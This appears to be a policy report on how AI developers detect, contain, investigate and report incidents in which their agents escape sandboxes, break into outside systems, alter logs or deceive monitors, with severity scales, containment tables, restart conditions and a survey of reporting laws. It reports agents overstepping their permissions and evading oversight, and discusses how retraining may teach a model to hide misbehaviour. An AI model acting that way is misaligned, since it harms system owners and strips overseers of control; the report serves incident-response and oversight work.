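These grades are of little use unless everyone knows what each one triggers. RAND found in July 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for an emergency response, and that developers' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation. One reason is that experts did not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions where people talked through an imagined crisis. The participants' priorities also included thresholds agreed in advance. Some official guidance does exist, including a guide to emergency response for generative AI services that a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

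The published scales were mostly written for governments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 begins with isolated incidents in real use. These levels suit an official watching the whole field. They would have misled a responder in July, because the attack on Hugging Face began inside a controlled test and would have stayed at level 1 until somebody noticed that the agents had left the test.

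*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) grades incidents by the response they justify. Class 0 covers anything that people can stop without disrupting more than a single data centre. Class 1 justifies wider restrictions on networks and computing, and Class 2 justifies shutting down critical infrastructure such as the power supply. The break-ins of summer 2026 would all fall into Class 0, so a company needs finer grades within that class.

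The scale below combines these proposals with OpenAI's 30-minute rule and is not any organisation's standard. It grades an event by how far the system got and whether the developer can still stop it. Responders can often work out both within the hour, while the full harm may take weeks.

| Level | Condition (any one is enough) | What staff do without further approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unexpected | A model does something nobody expected but stays within its permissions | Save the record and have someone read it within a working day. The run continues |
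| 2. Blocked attempt | A model tries to get round a restriction or hide an action, and fails | Call the duty responder and save all the evidence. Pause the run unless someone explains the whole record within 30 minutes |
| 3. Breach inside the company | A model uses access that nobody gave it, alters a log, joins other agents in unauthorised work or deceives an outsider | Stop every run with the same model and similar access. Revoke credentials. Put an incident lead in charge and wake senior security and research staff |
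| 4. Breach outside the company | A model enters or damages somebody else's system, or someone may have copied its weights out of the company | Stop the model and its close relatives throughout the company. Wake the chief executive. Start warning victims |
| 5. Beyond the developer's control | The developer cannot stop the system, copies are running on machines it does not control, or lives or essential services are in danger | Ask compute providers to cut the system off. Call government emergency contacts. Keep every restriction in place |

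If an event might belong to either of two levels, the responder should choose the higher one, and only the incident lead should be able to lower it. For the most dangerous conditions, suspicion should be enough to escalate. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes escalating immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, when model weights have left a company, a developer has lost control, or a system has helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The proposal concerns warnings between countries, but its reason, that there is little time to intervene, also applies inside a company.

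On this scale, the June alarm would have been level 3 because agents were moving around the network and working together, and OpenAI would have stopped the test that day. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would also have been level 3. The Medicare breach would have been level 4, which seems high for a breach that involved health statistics but no patient records. Starting at level 4 is probably still justified, because nobody knows in the first hour which files an agent has read, and the incident lead can lower the level the next morning.

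### Preserving evidence

From level 2 upwards, responders should save the evidence before they try to explain it. An agent may alter the records, as agents tried to do during the Hugging Face attack. Responders can also destroy evidence, because switching off a computer erases its memory and reinstalling a server removes the files an agent left there.

As well as the transcript, investigators will want the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, the credentials it could use, the network records and a timed list of what the responders did. Staff should store a copy of this evidence where neither the agent nor the team running the model can change it. They can also compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that will no longer match if anyone edits the file, and give the fingerprints to someone outside the company. Sceptical outsiders can then check that the evidence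 has not changed since the first night.

Responders also have to collect evidence early because people get attached to their first explanation. Once they have a plausible one, they may stop collecting evidence that does not fit it, and routine deletion may remove what they did not collect. The hacking test gave OpenAI's staff such an explanation in June.

Public explanations also appear quickly. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, written within days of OpenAI's admission in July, describes models that treated every obstacle to a higher score as a problem to solve. It also quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who blamed faulty reward functions and said that words such as "rogue" lead to groupthink. People had thus taken positions a month before anyone outside OpenAI had published an analysis of the transcripts, though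 this does not prove that early accounts mislead investigators.

O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams may let an intruder carry on unaware so that they can find out who it is and what it wants. A developer has less reason to wait when the agent is its own, because it knows whose agent it is and can later put the same model in a sealed copy of the same situation. Waiting can also allow more harm, as it did on 19 July, when agents went on reading OpenAI's secrets after the alarm. If a developer continuously copies its logs to separate storage, responders rarely have to choose between saving the evidence and stopping the agent. If they do have to choose at level 3 or above, they should stop the agent.

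### Containment from narrow to wide

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues described how a developer can restrict a model after release by blocking particular users, limiting how often people use it, removing some of its abilities, forbidding certain uses or shutting it down. They were writing about models that customers reach over the internet. In the worst incidents of 2026, there was no customer to block because the agents were working for the developer. The useful steps in such a case target the agent's access and the machines it runs on.

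The paper does not specify who should have authority over each step, so the last column of this table is a suggestion based on the severity scale above.

| Step | Cost | Limit | Who may order it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's tools, such as its browser | One task fails | Other copies keep their tools | Anyone on duty, or an automatic rule |
| Revoke credentials | Ordinary programs that use the same passwords and keys stop working | The agent may hold credentials that nobody knows about or that belong to another company | Duty responder |
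| Cut network access | Unrelated work on the same network stops | This does not recall anything that has already left | Duty responder |
| Stop a test or training run | Lost time and computing | Other teams may be running the same model or a close relative | Duty responder |
| Withdraw the service | Customers' products fail, including some that people depend on for safety | Copies outside the company keep running | Incident lead |
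| Ask the compute provider to cut power | Other users of the same machines may lose their work, and evidence in memory disappears | The system may also be running elsewhere | Incident lead, at level 5 |

The narrow steps are quick and easy to reverse, but they often leave another route open. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and took the software store offline in early July, but agents were back on the internet soon after the tests restarted. Commercial tools exist for this kind of step. Axios describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a company's whole account, and block the credentials involved. Salesforce claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but the company's claim alone doesn't show that it does.

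Stopping a training run costs more. In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. To stop a model everywhere, a company also needs an accurate list of where the model is running. OpenAI evidently lacked one when it shut down its experimental model in July.

Withdrawing a publicly available AI service can hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. A model that hospitals or energy companies have built into their systems is much harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on substitutes for these customers, such as an older model or human staff, and including the right to interrupt the service in contracts. They also suggest letting essential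 customers keep their access, but two of their hypothetical cases show the risk. In one, the company rejects the exemption because attackers could break into the exempt accounts. In the other, exempt customers keep receiving corrupted answers after everyone else has lost access. An older model may also be an unsafe substitute if it shares the tendency that caused the trouble.

Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can turn them off. The developer often rents these computers, so it needs to agree beforehand with the provider on who may request a shutdown and how the provider will verify the request. Otherwise a hoaxer could trigger a shutdown, or the provider might ignore a real request. In 2024 the Center for New American Security proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. Versions of this technology exist, but the centre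 says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

None of these steps works on a copy of a model that has left the company. If the model's weights are on a rented server abroad, its developer can ask the server's owner to act, and may have to ask several owners at once. O'Brien and colleagues leave downloadable models out of their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". Most cybersecurity professionals think the only answer to the harmful use of downloadable models is to use AI against it, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

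Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too large for one data centre would probably involve many cooperating agents or scattered copies, so the response would jump from a single building to whole networks, with few intermediate steps. He imagines a hostile system that hides pieces of itself on home devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts it once people relax the restrictions. For this reason he separates containment from neutralisation, which means removing the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. The only sure method he offers is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely.

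These scenarios are hypothetical, and no agent in the 2026 incidents is known to have done anything of the kind. Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection and verification, yet he says that shutting down critical infrastructure requires extremely high confidence in the facts. He concedes that officials may be unlikely to get it quickly. If he is right, the widest steps will nearly always come late. RAND warned in 2025 that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Both points favour taking the narrow steps early, while they cause little disruption and can still work.

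### Who may give the order

O'Brien and colleagues show why this matters with an invented case. At one in the morning, a copy of a public model starts hijacking requests meant for other copies, and about 15% of requests get unrelated answers. Customers see only a tenth of these answers directly, so at most 1.5% of all answers can draw a complaint. Over the next hour the share of unrelated answers doubles, which trips the company's automatic limit of 3%. By five the security team has concluded that this is a hack, and the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

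The case is hypothetical and was written to end well, but the team leader's authority is the part worth copying. A plan that requires the chief executive's consent has to wait until someone can reach the chief executive. The automatic limit worked less well. It counted complaints, which were only a small part of the problem, so it tripped later than it might have.

Some industries give far more people the power to stop work. Any operator on a Toyota production line can halt it by pulling a cord, and Amazon lets customer-support staff withdraw a product they think is defective. An AI developer can do the same for steps that are easy to undo. If a junior engineer mistakenly pauses a test for an hour, the company loses only an hour of testing. Engineers may still expect trouble for delaying a colleague's project, so the plan should promise in writing that nobody will suffer for a pause made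 in good faith. Fewer people should have the power to shut down a public service, because a mistaken shutdown could harm people and a saboteur could abuse the power.

Some steps may be too urgent to leave to people. Gruetzemacher compares automatic stops to the rules that halt share trading in a crash, and adds that if a stop fails, the system should end up disconnected. He recommends automatic stops for accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow. For a system that is working against its developer, he prefers deliberate steps that progressively more senior people authorise and that stay in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. In the first hour, a responder often cannot tell whether the problem is an accident or a hostile system. The safest course is to trigger the narrow steps automatically in either case, then assume the system is hostile when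 deciding whether to lift them.

OpenAI seems to be moving towards more automation. In August it was connecting some detections to limited automatic responses and leaving high-impact decisions to people. By September its stated goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios.

Once an event reaches level 3, one named person should be in charge, with a deputy for every shift. The lead should not manage the project that the shutdown would delay. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a single clear owner for the whole process, and suggest a security operations centre, a team that watches a company's systems day and night. The OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' message board in May would at least have had one person to tell if there had been such an owner.

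### Rehearsals

A written plan may name a person who has left the company or a switch that no longer works. RAND recommends that developers hold regular exercises to test their escalation procedures. O'Brien and colleagues propose training staff for the most likely and the most damaging events, and also for behaviour that nobody has foreseen. For unforeseen behaviour, the plan can offer only general severity thresholds, temporary measures and people to call.

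A discussion around a table is easy to arrange and can reveal that two managers each think the other one decides, but a company needs a live drill to find out whether revoking a credential really locks an agent out. In the drill, the duty responder has to stop a real but unimportant run at an awkward hour, with the chief executive out of reach. The organisers can measure the minutes from the alarm to each decision and check whether the saved evidence is complete, whether the compute provider answers the phone, and whether the team can work without the company's own chat system, which an agent might be reading. They should also include an alarm with a plausible innocent explanation, because OpenAI's staff faced one in June.

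Most publicly known exercises test something else. In a RAND series, participants play the senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a government response to an AI crisis. In October 2026 Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They thought the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. According to the reprint in Ya Libnan, the planning included testing worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies could influence the laws that followed. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

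OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* noted that companies in other industries sometimes rehearse for emergencies. Axios' account of the planning mentions no drill in which duty staff had to stop a running model, though OpenAI's description of its exercises is broad enough to include one.

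## Deciding whether to use the system again

Once responders have stopped a model, somebody has to decide whether the company will run it again. The simplest rule is that a developer should stop using a model it catches trying to escape. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris proposed this in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed*. They admit that it may look like an absurdly weak thing to ask, but they want developers to commit to it beforehand because a company may have to act quickly and many people will oppose a shutdown. Customers, for example, may have contracts that penalise the developer whenever the model is unavailable.

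### Why a developer might carry on

Shlegeris doubted that developers would follow the rule. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, also from 2024, he argued that they might well keep using the system. The evidence could look ambiguous. If an agent copies files to an outside server, one engineer may see an escape attempt and another a clumsy backup. Rivals may be close enough behind that the company would lose its lead by pausing for a month. Sceptics can also dismiss the behaviour, perhaps as the result of a badly worded instruction or an imitation of science fiction. Shlegeris discussed the same doubt in a podcast interview, Consistently Candid's *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*.

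A developer could also have a good reason to keep using the system. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers models that scheme, meaning they deliberately and secretly work against their developer. Even a responsible company might keep using such a model if its work would greatly reduce the danger from other companies' AI. But a company that mainly wants to keep its customers can make the same argument, and its own staff are not in a good position to judge which motive is behind the decision.

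Some researchers treat catching a misaligned model as the first step in repairing it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* makes it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let a developer correct course after building or releasing such a model. The hope is that people can learn to catch and fix misalignment even if they cannot prevent it. On this view, permanently stopping use of a model wastes a system that the developer could have repaired. But a developer who attempts a repair needs a way to tell whether the model is fixed or has become better at hiding its misalignment.

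### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work or held back a release at least five times in 2026. In each case the developer made the decision itself.

| Decision | What stopped | What carried on | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July | Internal access to one long-running model | Work with other models | New tests and monitoring, then limited access |
| OpenAI, July and August | Research runs with risky tools, two weeks of training on models meant for release, and the largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and testing | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
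| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, higher-risk training environments | Other training | – |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Customers' use, apparently | A closed network gap, further attack tests and repairs |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Models already released | – |

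The earliest pause involved a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but in limited internal use it also got round restrictions. In one case it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post results publicly, although staff had told it to post them only on the company's chat system. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that follows a whole session and can halt it.

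Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. That judgement looks generous in one case, where the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines. The attempt failed, but it would be level 2 on the severity scale suggested earlier, which is enough to call the duty responder.

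OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention since the model's return several weeks earlier. On the same day, OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The account may still have been accurate for the model it described, which the company was watching much more closely than its cybersecurity tests.

The second pause began right after that discovery. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way of running code and cleared the remaining work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training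 and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August, under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

Misconduct was only part of the reason for this pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, had said the company could no longer rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the critical level. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI might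 have paused for less time if it had been worried only about what its agents had done.

OpenAI was also writing its restart conditions while the work was stopped. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the company was supposed to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, before any model reached the critical level. It had not done so when it gave Astra that designation. OpenAI therefore set the standard and judged whether it had met it, while the work was, by its own account, causing great cost and delay.

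Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, where models practise tasks, for several weeks. This followed the discovery that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

OpenAI's September pause came closest to the simple rule. After an agent in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences again. OpenAI also promised never to resume training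 the model it had caught.

The first stop took longer than OpenAI's 30-minute rule allowed. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A plan therefore has to specify who checks that an automatic stop has worked.

The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, teams of AI agents attacked the company's research environments and found flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet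 that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

The 11 days run from the incident on 20 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done on the government sites. If the wider pause began only then, it lasted six days. OpenAI expects it will have to "hit pause" again.

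A few days into that pause, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a release is easier than withdrawing one, because no customer depends on the model yet.

### How far the record bears out the doubts

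OpenAI abandoned the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, as well as the model it caught in September. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Shlegeris, but neither model was on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI does not mention withdrawing it. The company believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, keeping Sol on sale was defensible, but the model still has the tendency that the safeguards restrain.

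People also made the arguments Shlegeris expected. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters at the August briefing that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency", partly to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere. According to Condon, President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and said that those who wanted to were trying to stop American progress. The year was still a mild test of the theory. Investigators concluded that the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored, and a developer might react differently to a model that was plainly trying to escape the developer's control.

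In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). The argument for the exception is that if a careful company stops and a close competitor does not, the competitor moves ahead and the public may be no safer.

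That argument has some force, but it weakens the commitment most when the race is close, which is also when a company will most want to carry on. Anthropic still paused some of its work that summer despite the change, but those pauses were limited and temporary, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if stopping meant losing its place to a rival.

### Why retraining may only hide the behaviour

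A developer that wants to keep using a model it has caught misbehaving will usually try to train the behaviour out of it. Training can penalise only conduct that the developer notices. Suppose engineers penalise an agent each time they catch it using a stolen password. The agent might learn not to use stolen passwords at all, or it might learn to avoid them only when somebody is likely to check. Either way, it would pass any test that it recognises as a test.

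Shlegeris of Redwood Research raises two further difficulties. Training on a handful of caught cases has little effect compared with all the training that shaped the model. The model may also infer from the new training that it was caught, then misbehave more stealthily or in another setting. Shlegeris expects training to work eventually, but thinks it might need hundreds or thousands of examples, which a developer that has just discovered its first case will not have.

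In the September incident, the agent got onto the internet even though, according to OpenAI, the reward signal in that training run "already correctly penalised this behaviour". Adding a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour has been fixed. However, the training was unfinished, and the incident doesn't show that the penalty taught the agent to hide.

A better repair starts by finding the cause. OpenAI investigated its long-running model and found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. It trained the model to remember them, and the model then kept to its instructions for longer. Developers can test an explanation like this in tasks very different from the original incident. If forgetting was the cause, violations should become more common as sessions get longer, and better memory should reduce them.

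Investigators also need to reproduce the misconduct before they test the repair. Otherwise, good behaviour in the test may mean only that they failed to recreate the situation. OpenAI cautions that a model does not always repeat what it did when the situation is replayed, because its behaviour is somewhat random and the rebuilt setting is imperfect.

For a test based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Sol's result is a useful comparison because it shows that the setting could provoke the behaviour. But Astra is a different model, so the test does not show that anyone repaired Sol.

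How much comfort to take from zero depends on the number of runs. If a model still misbehaved 56% of the time, ten clean runs in a row would be extremely unlikely, with a chance of about 0.03%. Ruling out rare misconduct takes far more work. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a fault:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a system completes 300 test runs without a violation, that is reasonable evidence that its violation rate is below 1%. A developer that then makes 100,000 runs could still see several hundred violations. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real work, and that the model behaves the same way when its input looks like a test. If the last assumption is false, more runs will not help. Testers need situations that did not appear in the model's training and that it cannot easily tell from ordinary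 work.

### Conditions for a restart

A company can write its restart conditions before it knows which model they will delay. The four conditions below draw on these cases and on Redwood Research's proposals, and are not any developer's standard. The last column of the table compares them with OpenAI's restart in October, which is the best documented.

| Condition | What would satisfy it | OpenAI's October restart |
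|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the cause | An explanation that predicts when the conduct will appear | OpenAI found the network gap and gave up the model |
| The behaviour is reproducible, then absent | The old model repeats it in a sealed setting, and the repaired one does not in new tests | OpenAI tested its defences with other agents and fixed what they found |
| Outsiders review the evidence | Reviewers with no stake in the product check the records and repairs before the restart | OpenAI announced the restart 22 days afterwards |
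| The decision-maker does not own the product's revenue | A named person or group can refuse, and the model stays off until they agree | OpenAI made the decision itself |

Giving up the caught model made the first two conditions less pressing, because there was no repaired model to test. But models with similar training may share its tendency to misbehave, so OpenAI would still want to know the cause.

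The developer could set out its answers as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Because the assumptions are written down, people can see when one fails. In its safety case for the September run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, which gave the company a clear reason to stop. A restart should require a new safety case that takes account of what the model did.

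Of the possible conditions for restarting a system, developers have come closest to trying outside review, though they have not adopted it. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to the Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Reviewers who find a weakness should also be allowed to check the fix, and if the weakness affects monitoring, they should be able to do so before the system is restarted.

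Redwood Research asks for much more in the worst cases. If a developer finds that a model in normal use is scheming, for instance by seriously trying to escape or sabotage research, it should say so publicly and halt nearly all use of every model that is at least as capable. It could restart only if an independent group with expertise in AI safety believed that restarting was the best way for the company to reduce risk. The company would have to publish the group's membership and the reasons beforehand. These terms would apply even if the company thought it had found and fixed the cause. Shlegeris calls this the bare minimum for a reasonable company and guesses that real companies will do less.

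Demanding all this after every pause would be a mistake. Outside reviewers may need weeks, and engineers who expect a stopped test to stay off for a month will hesitate to stop it. For incidents at the lower levels of the scale suggested earlier, an incident lead from another team could approve the restart within a day. The restart should wait for outside review if the breach extended outside the company or the model deceived its monitors.

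OpenAI already has something like an independent decision-maker. Its Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, can halt the release of a model. When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback.

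Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee can do this job. All its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. By September, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face attack. These are critics' findings, and OpenAI may have arrangements it has not published. The committee can only refuse a restart if it knows about it, so the plan should require the committee's approval and give it staff who can read the evidence.

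### Whether early catches weaken the public response

Some people in AI safety worry that catching misbehaviour early could make the world slower to act. Safety rules in fields such as aviation often followed fatal accidents, even when experts already knew about the danger. If developers keep stopping their models just in time, the public sees no harm and the companies may do little more than fix the immediate fault. Meanwhile the systems become more capable, and the first one to get past the controls may be much harder to stop.

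One reason to catch attempts early is that much serious misconduct would cause no visible disaster. A model that quietly spoils safety research, for example, may go unnoticed unless the developer is looking for it. A capable system might also avoid causing obvious damage until it had a good chance of success, and by then the damage would come too late to serve as a warning. Letting smaller harms happen in the hope that they lead to a better law would also mean that other people suffer those harms.

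The events of 2026 suggest that lawmakers and companies can respond to fairly limited harm. By August, American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) committed OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Three days later, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that call and OpenAI's plan to delay its sale of shares to the public. A bill in preparation and a call for restraint fall far short of a binding law, and the president remained opposed to slowing down.

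None of this shows whether an attempt stopped in time would have had the same effect. OpenAI described its long-running model's misconduct one day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, and it announced the September pause just after disclosing its agents' behaviour on government websites. In both cases the public heard about a contained problem and an outside one almost together. The outside incidents had one clear advantage as warnings, because Hugging Face, the Australian government and the Philadelphia police could all give their own accounts. When a developer stops an attempt inside its own network, the public will usually learn of it only if the developer or one of its employees discloses it.

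## Who must be told, and how fast

A developer that finds its agent has been inside someone else's computers may have to report it to a state office or the European Union, or may not have to report it at all, depending on where the developer operates and what the agent did. None of the main AI reporting laws requires the developer to tell the computers' owner. California and New York have both passed laws covering frontier developers, but as of late November 2026 only California's is in force.

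### What the laws require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. A company has to report a "critical safety incident", which the law limits to four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
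- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- People lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
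- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights the act's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days.

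The two states' deadlines also start running at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue that it has discovered nothing until its investigation is complete. New York's starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. The difference matters most when outsiders notice first. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced the software registry RubyGems to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), and OpenAI has said it is investigating. The attack may not meet either state's definition of an incident, but it shows how long a company can go without reaching an official conclusion.

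The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or by other means (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, a category based on what a system is used for. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

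US Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. It would cover only models that the Department of Commerce designates as capable enough to pose significant risks, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code | US House bill |
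|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in late November 2026 | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes for general-purpose models, though the code is voluntary | No |
| What to report | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents, which under the code include serious cybersecurity breaches | Attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights, and dangerous abilities such as attacking critical infrastructure |
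| What starts the clock | Discovery | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved | Discovery |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, other limits for other harms | 7 days |
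| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services. For the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services. For the 24-hour report, as in California | The EU's AI Office | Secretary of Commerce |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets | Protections for sensitive and classified information |
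| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

In both states, every frontier developer has a duty to report, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. For a company at that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. That is unlikely to lead a company to report something that could lose it a major customer.

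Another federal bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, was announced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy on 1 October 2026 and had not passed by 9 November. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they failed to take reasonable precautions. The article mentions no duty to report. Three Democratic senators have introduced a wider Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. All of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

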